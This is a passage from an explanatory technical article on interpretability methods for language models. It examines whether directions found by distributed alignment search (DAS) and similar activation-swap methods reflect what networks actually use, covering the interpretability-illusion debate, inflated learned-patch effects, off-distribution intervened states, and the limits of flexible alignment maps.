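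Any direction v is the sum of a null-space part and a row-space part. The null-space test removes the null-space part and repeats the swap along the row-space part. If v is faithful, the effect should remain, because the null-space part doesn't affect later layers and so shouldn't matter. If v is a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction, only the dormant direction is left, and the effect should mostly disappear.

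The residual stream has no such null space, because the later components together read all of it. Makelov and colleagues therefore used a substitute that counts only what three name-mover heads read through the weights that control where they attend. These weights read from 192 of the 768 dimensions.

| What is swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
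| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Its row-space part | 106.5% | 40.6% |

Patching the learned MLP direction removes almost half of the logit difference, although patching the entire layer slightly increases it. Removing the direction's null-space part reduces its effect by about 70%, compared with only about 10% for the residual-stream direction.

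Other measurements fit the same explanation. The MLP direction's two parts have lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the algebra predicts. The null-space part separates the two name orders much more clearly than the row-space part, so the row-space part is relatively dormant. Along the gradient direction, the MLP's output hardly varies with name order in normal runs but varies strongly after the swap.

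The illusion also occurs in subspaces with more than one dimension. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP reduced the logit difference by 62% and flipped 13% of answers. Makelov and colleagues then split each of the 100 directions into a null-space part and a row-space part and patched all 200 resulting dimensions. The reduction fell to 17%, even though they had patched more dimensions. As with neurons 1 and 2 in the toy network, patching both parts in full prevents one from changing the other. In the residual stream, the same procedure changed the reduction only from 190% to 200%.

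In the most telling control, Makelov and colleagues used an MLP with random weights. They fed it the same residual stream as the real layer and trained DAS on its hidden neurons. They then measured how the swap changed the random MLP's output and added that change to the real layer's output. The direction they found had an even larger effect than the one in the trained MLP. Since a random MLP has learned nothing about names, an effect of this kind can't be evidence that a layer has learned anything about them.

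### Why it may be common

Makelov and colleagues expect to find illusory directions wherever an unused MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP receives the signal, and its output matrix discards many dimensions of the hidden activations, so some direction in those disconnected dimensions will probably vary with the signal. The output matrix can also write to every direction in the residual stream, including the one that carries the signal to the later component. A swap that activates the right combination of hidden neurons will therefore produce the same signal, even if the MLP never normally produces that combination.

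If this is right, a search that runs DAS at every site will overcount the sites that hold a variable. A signal that passes from layer 3 to layer 10 could seem to be present in every MLP between them, and a representation that one component writes and one other reads would look distributed across the network. The argument is partly heuristic, since it assumes that the MLP's nonlinearity preserves enough of the signal. Makelov and colleagues support that assumption with measurements on GPT-2 small, but demonstrate the full illusion on only two tasks.

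### Changing facts in layers that may not store them

The other task is factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model (1.5 billion parameters). Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts that the model knew, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair and each layer, they trained a DAS direction in the MLP to make the model answer the first fact's prompt with the second fact's answer, such as giving Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

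Many of these swaps succeeded, but swapping the whole MLP layer or swapping along the row-space part had a negligible effect. The difference between the two subjects' activations also pointed mostly along the null-space part (cosine similarity of about 0.9, versus about 0.4 for the row-space part).

This result bears on model editing, which changes a network's weights in order to change what it knows. ROME, a method by Kevin Meng and colleagues, edits one fact by changing the output matrix W of a single MLP layer:

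W_new = W + a bᵀ

Here a and b are vectors, so the edit adds a rank-one matrix. For a hidden activation u, the edit adds (b · u) a to the layer's output. The vector a pushes the model towards the new answer, and b determines which activations trigger that push. ROME chooses a and b so that the edited layer gives the desired output for the subject and otherwise changes as little as possible.

A swap also adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the layer's output. If u_A and u_B are the hidden activations for the two subjects, swapping along v adds ((u_B − u_A) · v) Wv. An edit has the same effect on the layer's output at that token if a equals this vector and b · u_A = 1. In the toy network, let neurons 1 and 2 stand for the MLP and neuron 3 for a residual stream that bypasses it. The MLP's read weights are then (0, 2), and its state for x = 1 is (1, 0). The swap from 5 into 1 adds 4 to the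 output. The edit with a = 4 and b = (1, 0) also adds 4, because it changes the read weights to (4, 2) and so connects neuron 1, which previously had no effect on the output.

Unlike a swap, an edit stays in place for every token, so its side effects could spoil the result. Makelov and colleagues converted their swaps into edits and found negligible differences in the model's answers. They also did the reverse, approximating ROME's edits with interventions on a single direction. The two were very similar in layers 20 to 35. Removing the null-space part of those interventions cut their score for installing the new fact to below 0.001, on a scale where 1 is complete success.

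This could explain why ROME can work even in layers where a fact is supposedly not stored, a result that Makelov and colleagues attribute to Peter Hase and colleagues (2023). An edit needs only an activation that identifies the subject and a way to write the new answer, and many MLP layers have both. An edit can succeed by creating a new pathway, so its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact beforehand. It also doesn't show that the model's knowledge has changed throughout, because editing one fact often fails to update others that depend on it.

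### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)’s “Interpretability Illusion” Arguments*, reject both the experimental case and the label "illusion". Their most direct objection is that the MLP direction flips only 4.2% of answers, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% right on the task. In their own work on Alpaca's price comparisons, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was around 85% even in demanding tests. They interpret the 4.2% result as a failure to find any relevant structure, in which case there would be no illusion.

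They also argue that the logit-difference measure exaggerates small effects. Suppose a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the wrong name 0.495, and a swap changes these to 0.5025 and 0.4975. The logit difference falls by 50%, but the model's behaviour is practically the same. This warning is fair, but it applies less well here because the average logit difference before the swap was about 3.3, not close to zero.

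Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components contribute to the signal. If three heads each supply a third of a signal, replacing one of them won't flip many answers, even though that head clearly matters. If replacing one component alone removes half of the logit difference, that component would therefore count as an important part of the circuit.

Wu and colleagues' experiments support this defence. They repeated the search for name position with DAS and got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP's hidden neurons, close to the original results. Each attention head in layer 8 scored 0% when tested alone. When they left heads out of the full set one at a time, the IIA fell most for heads 6 and 10, both of which the earlier circuit analysis had identified. Those two heads together still scored less than 20%. An IIA near zero at one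 component therefore doesn't show that the component has no role, particularly when the signal is distributed over several heads.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to match the causal model "return the source's answer", which any network that produces the answer will match in some way. Many directions could probably pass this test, and there is no reason to expect them to work for other facts. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the original paper, acknowledges that the effect seems to be strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. The name-position experiment avoids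 this problem because its test prompts had new names and a new template.

Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that such pathways are real properties of the network, "simply facts about how networks work". In their view, if changing an activation in a certain way reliably changes the answer, this reveals something about the network's causal structure, even if no ordinary input makes that change. They agree that directions like the one in GPT-2's MLP will be common.

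### A correct direction that fails the test

The reply's main technical argument applies the null-space test to the toy network's neuron 3, the direction (0, 0, 1) that Makelov and colleagues treat as obviously correct. The read weights are (0, 2, 1), so the row space is the line through that vector. The direction splits into

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first term is in the null space, since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0, and the second is in the row space. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the two states differ by (4, 0, 4). The difference along the row-space part is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the swap adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) to the state and the output rises from 1 to 1.8. Swapping along the full direction raises it to 5. Keeping only the row-space part removes 80% of the correct direction's effect, so the test classifies that direction as an illusion.

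Wu and colleagues conclude from this, more generally, that a faithful representation can have a large component that has no effect on later layers, because earlier layers happened to produce it. A network's inputs usually produce states that cover only part of the activation space, and there is no reason for that part to be perpendicular to the next layer's null space.

However, the 80% loss depends on the length of the row-space part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is only 0.45, whereas the swap formula assumes a direction of length 1. Rescaling the part to length 1 removes the loss. The direction becomes (0, 0.89, 0.45), and swapping along it produces the state (1, 1.6, 1.8), for which the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does this rescaling, but they incorrectly state that it would make the loss even larger. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show that the correct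 toy direction fails the test as Makelov and colleagues ran it on GPT-2.

The toy network is a poor illustration of the test. The illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the rescaled test, because the row space has only one dimension and the illusory and correct directions have the same rescaled row-space part. Without rescaling, the illusory direction loses 60% of its effect, which is less than the correct direction loses. Neither version of the test distinguishes the two directions as Makelov and colleagues intended.

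The test works as intended if neurons 1 and 2 stand for the MLP and neuron 3 for the residual stream that bypasses it. The MLP's null space is then neuron 1, and its row space is neuron 2. The row-space part of the illusory direction is neuron 2 alone, and swapping it has no effect, so the test detects the illusion. This version is closer to the GPT-2 experiment, because the signal in GPT-2 mostly bypasses the MLP. But the test's result depends on treating the MLP and the bypass as separate units.

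### The choice of axes

Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels "disconnected", "dormant" and "correct" in the toy network depend on the axes. The same network has another description, in which the illusory direction is one of the axes:

| New axis | Weight from the input | Weight to the output | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | Carries the signal |
| (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | −1.22 | 0 | Disconnected |
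| (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | 1.73 | Dormant |

In these axes, the direction that looked illusory carries the whole signal, since 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. The network's behaviour is equally consistent with both descriptions.

Wu and colleagues describe the network in a third way. With the axes (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, 0)/√2 and neuron 3, it computes x − x + x, which is three copies of the input, two of which cancel. Replacing the first copy with the source value x′ gives x′ − x + x = x′, and replacing the last copy also gives x′. Both copies satisfy the same causal model, so swaps of this kind can't determine which is the "real" one. Wu and colleagues consider such ambiguity normal in causal abstraction.

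The same reinterpretation could apply to GPT-2. The layer-8 MLP may contain two subspaces that carry name position and have opposite effects, which cancel when the whole layer is swapped. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible and that other researchers have found attention heads that work against each other, but they consider it unlikely for three reasons. First, strong features that cancel almost exactly should be rare. Second, nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need to contain such a pair, although the circuits researchers have mapped usually involve few components. Third, the random-weight MLP contains a suitable direction even though training never gave it a role.

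They also argue that the freedom to rotate the toy network's axes doesn't carry over to GPT-2. A comparable rotation would have to mix the MLP's hidden neurons with the attention heads' outputs to the residual stream, which would produce a worse explanation because heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on evidence about transformers in general rather than on the swap. A researcher who reports that a direction is illusory is therefore assuming that MLPs and attention heads are the right units.

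### What remains disputed

Atticus Geiger, who led the work that introduced DAS, is an author of both the reply and the published version of the original paper, so the two sides of the disagreement overlap. Much of the disagreement is about which claim a swap should support. The experiment shows that changing the MLP along a certain direction can change GPT-2's answer. But the evidence is against the claim that GPT-2 uses that direction to keep track of the names, because the layer's normal output barely varies with name order and swapping the whole layer doesn't impair the answer.

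Makelov and colleagues also object that swapping along the MLP direction takes activations outside their normal range. This objection isn't decisive on its own, because even swapping neuron 3 in the toy network produces a state, (1, 0, 5), that no input produces. Neurons 1 and 3 are always equal in normal runs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this problem is widespread. Suppose that a network's normal states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. With enough swaps, the same thing happens for almost any shape. The paper also measures such departures in real models for three common kinds of intervention, including Boundless DAS.

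Grant and colleagues divide these departures into harmless and harmful ones. A change confined to the null space of the next layer's weights is harmless to a claim about that layer's output, because it leaves the output unchanged. A change that activates a hidden pathway is harmful if the researcher claims to have found the pathway that the network normally uses. They stress that the same departure can be harmless to one claim and harmful to another. For example, a change in the null space can still mislead someone who is studying what each weight contributes. Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the reply to Makelov and colleagues, also co-wrote this paper, which treats hidden pathways as a danger for some claims.

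The dispute also leaves open how large the problem is. The MLP direction's effect was large only compared with the effect of swapping its whole layer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) generalizes that comparison and derives the illusion as a special case of learned swaps that have a larger effect than patching the whole state.

### Why the residual stream is thought safer

Both groups got their best results in the residual stream, and Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS there. Anything one layer passes to a later one at the same token position must go through the stream, but it can bypass an MLP's hidden neurons. DAS can therefore end up searching an MLP for a variable that the MLP has nothing to do with, whereas the stream at least contains a real signal to find.

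The published version goes further and argues that a direction in such a bottleneck can't be both dormant and causal, because no earlier component could activate it without passing through the site of the swap. This is too strong as a general rule, because the three hidden neurons of the toy network are also a complete bottleneck, and neuron 2 is both dormant and causal. A bottleneck guarantees that the signal passes through the site, but not that a particular learned direction carries it.

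The better evidence for the residual-stream direction comes from the components that write to it and read from it. Makelov and colleagues measured each head's and MLP's contribution along the direction, and found that only the heads known to supply the name-position signal contributed differently for the two name orders. On the reading side, the direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient of the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This agreement is independent of the DAS training that produced the direction, because the gradient came from the name-mover heads. The MLP direction fails the check on what writes to it, because the layer hardly writes the name-position signal unless a swap forces it to.

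## Learned patches that do more than the whole state

In GPT-2's layer-8 MLP, swapping one learned direction moved the answer much further than swapping the whole layer, even though the layer contains that direction. Other learned swaps do the same. If a larger effect is stronger evidence that a site carries a variable, then part of the state would seem to carry more of the variable than the whole state. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026), Toygar Tanyel and Serkan Ayvaz tested whether the extra effect comes from the network or from the loss used to train the direction, and they traced most of it to the loss.

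### How a part can exceed the whole

Suppose a state has two coordinates, and changing the input from base to source changes the state by Δ = (1, 0). Suppose also that the output's gradient with respect to the state is w = (1, 1). To first order, ignoring curvature in the later layers, a change v in the state changes the output by w · v. Whole-state patching makes the full change Δ, so its effect is w · Δ = 1.

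Swapping along a direction d of length 1 changes the state by (d · Δ) d, so its effect is

effect(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

| Direction swapped | Change in the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), along Δ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1), perpendicular to Δ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.92, 0.38), halfway between Δ and w | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.207 |
| (−0.38, 0.92), perpendicular to the halfway direction | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.207 |

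The first two effects add up to 1, and so do the last two. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that however a state is divided into perpendicular parts, the parts' effects add up, to first order, to the effect of the whole state. One part's effect can therefore exceed that of the whole state only if the rest of the state has the opposite effect on the output.

The halfway direction has the largest effect of any single direction. Its extra 0.207 comes from raising the second coordinate by 0.35, which changing the input does not affect. The remainder has a negative effect only because it lowers that coordinate back down. If the gradient were (0, 1), patching the whole state would have no effect, but patching the halfway direction would still have an effect of 1/2, as in the subspace-patching illusion.

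A patch to part of the state can also have a larger effect than a whole-state patch because it correctly isolates one variable. Suppose the source differs from the base in two variables, one on each coordinate, so that Δ = (1, 1), and the gradient is (2, −1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, while patching only the first variable has an effect of 2 because it leaves out the second variable's opposite effect. A larger effect than the whole-state patch therefore doesn't show by itself whether a method has isolated a variable or found a direction that overshoots.

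### Losses that reward a larger effect

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the patched model gives to the source's answer. Suppose the model gives this answer a probability of 0.8 when run on the source input. A swap that reproduces this probability has a loss of 0.22, but a swap that raises it to 0.95 has a loss of 0.05. Training therefore favours the second swap, which makes the model more confident than the source input does. In the two-coordinate example, this loss moves the learned direction away from Δ and towards the halfway direction.

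A squared-error loss with the whole-state effect as its target avoids this problem, because overshooting the target increases the loss. Simpler methods, such as taking a difference of means, also avoid it. This difference is the average state for one kind of input minus the average for the other. Computing it involves no swaps, so it isn't optimized for a larger effect.

In 2026, Bao and colleagues proposed another remedy, CDAS. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, CDAS makes the same kind of swap as DAS but trains it to match the model's full next-token distribution on the source input. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. Bao and colleagues argue that losses that maximize the probability of an answer make steering prone to overfitting. In the example above, the target would be 0.8, and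 CDAS would penalize 0.95.

### Results at the last state

Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested these losses on the residual stream at the last token, after the final layer. The model computes its answer from this state alone, so replacing all of it has exactly the same effect as running the source input. They call this the total effect, measure it as the change in the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer, and use it as the unit for the effects of learned patches. A learned patch with an effect of 2 changes the log odds twice as much as switching to the source input does.

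They used 90 tasks on grammar, sentiment, facts and names, and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. For each task and model, they trained one-dimensional DAS with different losses from the same three starting directions. They dropped combinations with too few test pairs or no clear total effect, which left 1,168 cases.

With cross-entropy, DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole state in 1,103 cases, and its median effect was 2.34. With the squared error, its effect differed from the total effect by a median of 3.0%. CDAS also came close to the total effect in most cases, with median effects between 0.91 and 1.06 depending on the model, but individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95. The network, the data and the starting directions were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the loss.

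The theory also predicts how large the excess can be. If all the pairs share one gradient direction, the largest effect of a single direction, relative to the whole, is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the average change in the state. At 45 degrees this gives 1.207, as in the example. In tasks with only two possible answers, the measured angle had a median of 79.7 degrees, which gives about 3.3. Calculated before any training, the formula predicted the largest effect that a search could find to within a median of 2.1–5.6%, depending on the model. That accuracy is good evidence for the geometric explanation.

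Most of the exceptions can also be explained. In 27 cases, the task was to name one person out of many possible pairs of names. The gradients differed between pairs, so no single direction could work for all of them. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used DAS to swap 16 dimensions, the effect was larger than that of swapping the whole state in all 27 cases. In another 27 cases, the base's answer was the word "ever", to which the models already assigned a very low probability. Lowering that probability further barely reduces the cross-entropy loss, so DAS left that part of the possible effect unused.

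The excess could be legitimate if a second variable was working against the first. Tanyel and Ayvaz used tasks from the CausalGym benchmark, whose pairs for subject–verb agreement change the noun as well as its number, such as "senators" and "minister". They built new pairs that changed only the number, and the DAS patch still had a larger effect than patching the whole state in all 84 cases. This rules out the change of noun as the explanation, although some other property of plural forms could still work against number.

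Testing on new examples isn't enough to remove the excess. On unseen RAVEL prompts, DAS exceeded the whole state in 223 of the 224 cases in which some direction could. Held-out testing removes the part of the effect that depends on particular training examples, but not an overshoot that works on every example. Changing the grammatical construction was a harder test. The median effect fell to 0.45, and some direction could still exceed the whole state in only 97 of 210 cases.

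The problem also grows with model size. Across three families of three models each, the effect of DAS rose from the smallest model to the largest by a median of 16–29% per task, relative to the total effect. In two of the families, the largest model differs from the smaller ones in other ways, so size may not be the only cause.

### Results inside the network

Earlier in the network, other token positions also carry information to the answer, so replacing the state at one site usually has less than the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the effects of DAS and whole-state patching at each site, for 78 tasks in six small models with up to a billion parameters. Each site was a word or phrase at one layer. They call a learned effect inflated if it is larger than the whole-state effect at the same site.

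DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in input could reach. At 4,300 sites, DAS had a positive effect but whole-state patching had no detectable positive effect, even in combination with one other part of the sentence. Tanyel and Ayvaz call these sites off-route because the information doesn't seem to pass through them.

Most off-route effects are small, with a median of 0.04 of the total effect and nine in ten below 0.43. But they occur at nearly a quarter of the sites tested, so counting every site with a DAS effect would make the variable seem much more widely distributed than it is. Accuracy can mislead in the same way, since at 8,800 of the 16,489 sites with inflated effects, DAS made the model prefer the source's answer significantly more often than whole-state patching did.

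Much of the excess comes from changing what later attention heads attend to. An attention head computes a score for each earlier position and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The conversion is exponential, so a moderate increase in score can make a position with almost no weight dominate the head's output. Suppose a head gives a position a weight of 0.01 and doesn't read any of the change between base and source. Whole-state patching then leaves the weight at 0.01, at least to first order. A learned direction can mix the change with a direction that the head does read. If that raises the score by 6, the weight rises to 0.80.

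To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz froze every later attention weight at its value from the base run. Freezing them removed 75% of the summed effect of DAS at off-route sites. Across all sites, it removed 39% of the effect of DAS but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

In one example, the writer of a movie review found the film "sweet" and "cherished" it, while the source review uses "vile" and "hated" instead. Replacing the whole state at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced 0.09 of the total effect, while patching the DAS direction produced 0.86. With attention frozen, the DAS effect also fell to 0.09.

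Inside the network, the target matters as well as the loss. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS with squared error to match the total effect, its patches still had larger effects than whole-state patches at most sites, because patching the whole state at a typical site produces only part of the total effect. When they used the same loss to match each site's own whole-state effect, the learned effects stayed close to it. CDAS also uses too large a target at most sites, because it trains every site to reproduce the model's behaviour on the source input. At the 4,630 sites where whole-state patching had no detectable positive effect, CDAS produced off-route effects at 3,720, and cross-entropy training produced them at 4,300.

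A direction can have an inflated effect without being trained. Tanyel and Ayvaz computed two directions at each site without running a swap, the difference of means and the average gradient. Summed over the sites where the comparison was possible, these had 0.88 and 0.93 times the effect of whole-state patching, and the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times. This strongly supports the geometric account, because nobody had optimized the halfway direction to change the answer.

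### CausalGym and its control tasks

These results change what rankings based on effect size mean. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven ways of finding a direction, using 29 linguistic tasks and the Pythia models. In one task, the model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". The score is the change in log odds when a swap replaces one subject's information with the other's. A method's overall score is its best result across parts of the sentence at each layer, averaged over layers.

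DAS came first by a wide margin. But Arora and colleagues suspected that it could produce almost any output, so they added control tasks in which arbitrary words replaced the correct ones. For example, the model had to output "dog" where the right answer was "he" and "give" where it was "she". A model would not have learned to link those words to gender. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. High selectivity means that the effect depends on the real answer words.

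| Pythia model | DAS score | Probe score | Mean-difference score | DAS selectivity | Probe selectivity | Mean-difference selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 410M | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

In the largest model, DAS scored almost three times as high as the probe but was less selective than both the probe and the difference of means. DAS must have averaged at least 7.5 on the arbitrary words at the sites where it did best, given the gap between its score and its selectivity. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of its advantage comes from access to the model's outputs during training. They also found that DAS had an effect in a newly initialized model.

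The decomposition suggests how DAS can succeed on a control task. The state changes with the subject's gender along one direction, and some other direction affects the choice between "dog" and "give". If the two are perpendicular, patching the whole state has little effect on that choice, but patching only along a direction halfway between them makes the gender difference affect it.

CausalGym also reports whole-state patching as a baseline. When Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published scores by this baseline, the median for DAS was 2.1–3.1, depending on the size of the model, while the other methods were usually below 1. Part of their shortfall came from a bug in the released code, which mixes up the token positions of the base and the source in 19 of the 29 tasks. Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed the bug and reran those tasks on five models. The difference of means and the probes then nearly matched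 whole-state patching, at 0.96–0.98 and 0.96–1.00 of its score, while DAS stayed above 1 on every task.

Whole-state patching supports some of Arora and colleagues' conclusions about how Pythia-1B computes whether "any" can follow a phrase such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed". Under both methods, information about the negation moves from "No" to "that", then to the auxiliary verb, and finally to the main verb. However, DAS also gives an effect of 1.1–1.4 times the total at "No" between layers 6 and 8, where whole-state patching gives at most 0.06. By then the network has moved the information elsewhere, so a map based on DAS alone would show a copy that the network hardly uses.

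### A check for learned effects

Control tasks reveal that a method is too flexible for a whole task, but they don't show which sites are affected. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a comparison at each site:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the site, both alone and as an addition to a patch at one other part of the sentence in the same layer. Use the larger value, with its margin of error. At the last state, use the total effect.
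2. Divide the learned effect by this value. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the choice of direction, and don't count it as extra evidence about the site.
3. If the whole-state effect isn't clearly above zero, don't treat a learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend freezing attention to find out how much of the learned effect depends on it. The check needs at most five patched runs of the model per test pair, and no training. The table shows the results for the movie review, with effects as shares of the total effect.

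| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | Removed by freezing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Last state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "I" before "cherished", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | – | 88% |

A 2024 study by Curt Tigges and colleagues reported that patching a DAS direction for sentiment restored 109.8% of the difference between two runs, at a site where whole-state patching restores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the experiment and got 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. Because that interval includes 100%, the data can't establish that the published effect is inflated, although it looks inflated.

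The check measures the size of an effect and can't show whether the direction is right. In the first example, swapping along the gradient, (0.71, 0.71), has an effect of exactly 1, the same as swapping along Δ, so both directions pass even though they are 45 degrees apart. The illusory direction in Makelov and colleagues' toy network also passes, because it has the same effect as the whole state. But the residual-stream direction that they validated by other means fails, because it has a larger effect than its whole state. A ratio above 1 is therefore a reason to discount the excess, but not to reject the direction.

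The reference value combines at most two parts of a sentence, so it would miss a contribution that appears only when three or more parts change together. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only one-dimensional swaps inside the network and measured only models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

### States outside the natural range

The halfway direction overshoots by changing a coordinate that the input doesn't change, so it can put the network in a state that no input produces. Grant and colleagues showed with their circle example that ordinary swaps can do this too. They also point out that coordinate swaps are certain to stay within the natural range only if every combination of naturally occurring coordinate values also occurs naturally. If the natural states form a solid shape without dents, they meet this condition only when the shape is a box aligned with the axes. Correlated coordinates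 break the condition, and most real data contain correlations.

Some unnatural combinations are harmless. Suppose two variables usually rise together, but later layers use only the sign of the second. A swap could combine a high value of the first with a low positive value of the second, which never happens on normal inputs. The output would be the same as if the second value were high, so the swap can still correctly show which variables affect the answer.

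Grant and colleagues' harmful case is a small circuit with three hidden units, which assigns an input to class A if the units' total activity is positive. Natural A inputs activate only the first or the second unit, and natural B inputs activate none. The researchers added the difference between the average A state and the average B state to each of two B states. The circuit then classified both as A, so the intervention seemed to work. But in one of them the activity came entirely from the third unit, which plays no part in the circuit's normal behaviour because no natural input activates it.

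Such a change can also have effects that a test misses. Grant and colleagues extended the circuit with a third class, C, and a signal from the surrounding context. With a weak signal, the altered state still gives A. It gives C once the signal passes 0.75, whereas natural states give C only when the signal is at least 1.25. A researcher who tested only weak signals would wrongly conclude that the swap had changed nothing else. Testing every context isn't feasible, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far swapped states depart from natural ones and testing swaps in varied contexts.

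They also tried to reduce the departures with an extra loss, the counterfactual latent loss. For each swap, they average natural states that have the variable values the swapped state should have. The loss penalizes the swapped state's distance from that average and any difference in direction. They added it to Boundless DAS on the price-comparison task from Wu and colleagues' study of Alpaca. With a small weight on the loss, the swapped states moved closer to the natural ones and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) did not fall.

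In a synthetic task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues trained with only a modified version of the loss, without using the network's answers. The distance between the swapped and natural distributions fell from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 0.99 with both losses. The learned directions also worked better on classes left out of training. Across 30 runs, accuracy on these classes was higher when the swapped states stayed closer to natural ones during training, and this closeness accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. This suggests that staying near natural states helps a direction generalize, at least in a simple setting.

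A state can be close to an average of natural states and still not behave like a natural state. In the circuit with three hidden units, the average of the two natural A states produces no activity, so the circuit wouldn't classify it as A. Pulling a swapped state towards that average could make it look more natural without making the circuit treat it like a natural A state. Grant and colleagues say that the loss lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate them.

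Another option is to restrict where DAS may search. Tanyel and Ayvaz consider limiting it to an eight-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional state, spanned by the direction in which the input moves the state and seven random directions. At an angle of 80 degrees, they calculate to first order that this would reduce the largest possible effect from 3.38 times the whole-state effect to about 1.03 times. They haven't tested this on trained models.

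### How a defender could read the excess

The excess partly supports Wu and colleagues' view that such effects reveal real causal structure. The output does move further, and the network's weights and inputs determine how far any direction can move it. Tanyel and Ayvaz accept both points. Knowing how far a direction can move the output also helps anyone who wants to steer a model by changing its activations.

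A defender could also object to whole-state patching as the standard because it replaces everything at a site. When the base and source differ in several variables, swapping only one of them may rightly have a larger effect. This is a good objection for pairs like RAVEL's, which require other attributes to stay the same. It is less convincing for pairs that differ in only one variable, and the agreement experiment found that learned patches had a larger effect there too.

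Like GPT-2's layer-8 MLP, an off-route site might also contain two subspaces that carry the variable and cancel each other out. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that later layers receive only the net result, which is close to zero. This shows that the site contributes little on these inputs, but the two subspaces could still exist. DAS also finds effects in newly initialized models, which is stronger evidence against treating every learned effect as a discovery about what training built.

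The defender's reading therefore supports a claim about what someone can make the network do, but not about what it normally does at that site. The gap would narrow if an unusual input, and not only an edit, could activate an off-route pathway, but Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether one can. They also warn, though they haven't tested this, that an edit trained to remove a harmful behaviour may suppress it through a route the network doesn't normally use and leave the usual route intact.

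## Flexible alignment maps and explanations that are not unique

The rotation that DAS learns is one kind of alignment map, a function that translates activations into the variables of a high-level causal model. Causal abstraction allows any reversible map, because a researcher can translate the activations, make the swap and translate the result back. Non-linear maps can isolate variables that no rotation can, but they can also produce variables that the network doesn't use. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proved in 2025 that if the map is unrestricted, nearly any network matches every algorithm that solves its task. The apparent location of a variable therefore depends on which maps the researcher allows.

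### The theorem and its proof

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that makes the network give it.
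4. The algorithm fits inside the network. Each variable can have its own neuron, in an order that matches the algorithm's steps, and every layer has a neuron to spare.
5. The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

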